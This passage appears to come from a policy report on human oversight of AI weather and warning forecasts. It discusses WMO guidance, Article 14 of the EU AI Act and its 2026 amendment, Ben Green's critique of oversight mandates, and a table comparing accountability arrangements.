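The guidelines are for developers and offer no guidance on control and accountability to the launch directors and safety officers who most need it. The omission is understandable, since a developer can't supervise a launch she doesn't know about. But the white paper also states that human supervision would be crucial in catastrophe prevention, where other people build on the forecast. In its flood example, an automated decision leads to a missed evacuation, and responsibility becomes hard to assign if nobody understands the model's logic.

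Developers can provide documentation. Benn-Maksimovic and colleagues want users to receive information about a model's intended tasks, tests and failure modes, which they consider necessary for judging the risks of anything built on the model. They also think that AI agents that might one day release weather balloons or send out warnings automatically would require new forms of oversight. Warnings would need much more oversight than balloon releases, because a false warning could empty a town and a wasted balloon costs little.

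The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, published *Forecasting the Future*, in which Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) say AI developers should respect the "single authoritative voice" of each country's national weather service in issuing warnings. If everyone followed this, the national service would answer for a warning whichever company's model it had used. Benn-Maksimovic and colleagues similarly worry that AI forecasts could bypass official channels and confuse the public with conflicting information.

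Jean and colleagues, senior figures at WMO and ECMWF, expect that some routine forecasts may become fully automatic, while forecasts and warnings that protect lives will "probably remain under scrutiny of human experts". This is a prediction, not a formal rule, and it does not define scrutiny. The term would cover both a forecaster who compares the warning with the radar and one who only glances at it before sending it.

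More detailed rules may follow. The article tasks a WMO advisory group with examining whether the existing framework for numerical weather models is sufficient for AI. EUMETNET, a network of 33 European weather services, set up a working group on AI ethics at the end of 2025.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU legally requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, whose current text the European Commission publishes online, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Other articles require automatic logs, reports of serious incidents, and overseers with the necessary training and authority.

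Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a result from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. It doesn't require a person to approve every output from other systems, but overseers must be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation". An override form that takes longer to complete than the time available would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

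Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems, probably doesn't cover an ordinary weather forecast. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its use is on a list in the Act. The list's infrastructure section covers safety components for digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. Weather forecasting and rocket launches are not on the list. Benn-Maksimovic and colleagues also think the Act might cover systems built on a forecast but not forecasting itself.

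The European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, narrows the meaning of "safety component" to systems that the developer intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A general AI weather model would not qualify, but software that used its wind forecast to shut down a gas pipeline might. The list also includes AI that sets priorities for sending out emergency services, so it could cover a tool that used a plume forecast to decide where ambulances go first. Because the developer's stated purpose matters, a model that many towns rely on for safety could stay outside the rules if its developer offers it only for general use.

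One requirement does apply to weather services, because it covers all organisations that develop or use AI, whatever the risk. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The amendment weakened this, so they now only have to take measures that support such understanding.

The EU AI Act exempts AI designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the European Commission's questions and answers about the Act. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a vendor sold the same pipeline software to an army and a gas company, only the army's use would be exempt. Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, warns that national security can be hard to distinguish from public security. An army unit that ran an AI plume model to help a town after a chemical accident could raise that problem.

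No developer has to comply with Article 14 yet, so nobody can say whether it works in practice. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the special list, according to the National Law Review. The rules start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Can a signature make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that people generally can't provide the required oversight. He also found that requiring it anyway lends legitimacy to faulty algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

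An invented example shows how this could happen with forecasts. Suppose a weather service will tolerate missing 1% of dangerous wind shifts, and its AI model misses 5%. Managers approve the model anyway because they assume forecasters will catch 80% of the misses, which would bring the rate down to 1%. If the forecasters catch only 20%, the service misses 4% of the shifts, four times its limit. The human check reduces the misses, but because the managers overestimated it, they approved a model they would otherwise have rejected.

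Time pressure makes the assumption less realistic. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green points out that overseers often have many cases to review and little time. He was discussing systems such as the one that bans Gmail accounts, but the forecaster with four minutes was also short of time.

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

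Weather services can partly answer Green because they find out within hours or days whether a forecast was right, whereas a court that uses an algorithm to decide whom to release never learns what the people it kept in jail would have done. Forecasters have a measured record of improving on single numerical models, so a service could produce the evidence Green asks for on everyday weather, but not on rare disasters. When deciding whether to approve a model, a service should therefore assume that forecasters will catch none of the model's rare errors unless tests show otherwise.

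Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can create an illusion of control, and they propose spreading it over several layers. This helps if the layers catch different errors, but otherwise the extra sign-offs may give managers more confidence without making anyone safer.

A signature can also show who accepted a risk, a purpose that Green's objection doesn't address. A launch director who says "go" accepts a risk on behalf of the company, and a person has to make that choice even if they can't detect a single error in the model. Problems arise when others treat her approval as proof that someone checked the forecast. Organisations could avoid this by asking the forecaster to state what they checked and the decision authority to state separately what risk she accepts.

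The table compares the arrangements as they would apply to an AI forecast, or as they work in the field they come from.

| Arrangement | Who makes the decision | What the record contains | What triggers a review | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for a named use | An official who doesn't benefit from the operation | Approved uses, limits and test results | A new version or a new use | Mixed: JPMorgan's reviewers approved a faulty model under pressure |
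| Decision log | The forecaster and decision authority, as before | Model version, inputs, forecast, forecaster's own estimate and overrides | Poor calibration, or a large disagreement with the model | Makes it possible to measure skill, but no proof that it reduces errors |
| Named owner | The owner, who can withdraw the model | A list of models, uses and owners | A reported fault | No measurements |
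| NASA's technical authority | The programme manager, with the authority's agreement | Objections, and who accepted the risk | A waiver or a disagreement | Objections reached the top in 2006, but 22 safe flights are too few to show lower risk |
| Blame-free reporting | Nobody, since it only collects information | Reports without names | An error or near miss | Far more reports in Denmark, with no proof of fewer accidents |
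| Layered oversight in air traffic control | Controllers and supervisors, while compliance staff can suspend the system | Every action, and the wind estimate behind a prediction | An incident, a scheduled check or a system change | A worked example without safety measurements |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The assigned overseer, who can override or stop the system | Automatic logs | A serious incident | None yet, because the rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest |
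| Green's institutional review | The agency, after public review | The case for the algorithm and evidence that oversight works | A proposal to adopt an algorithm | A proposal, untested for forecasts |
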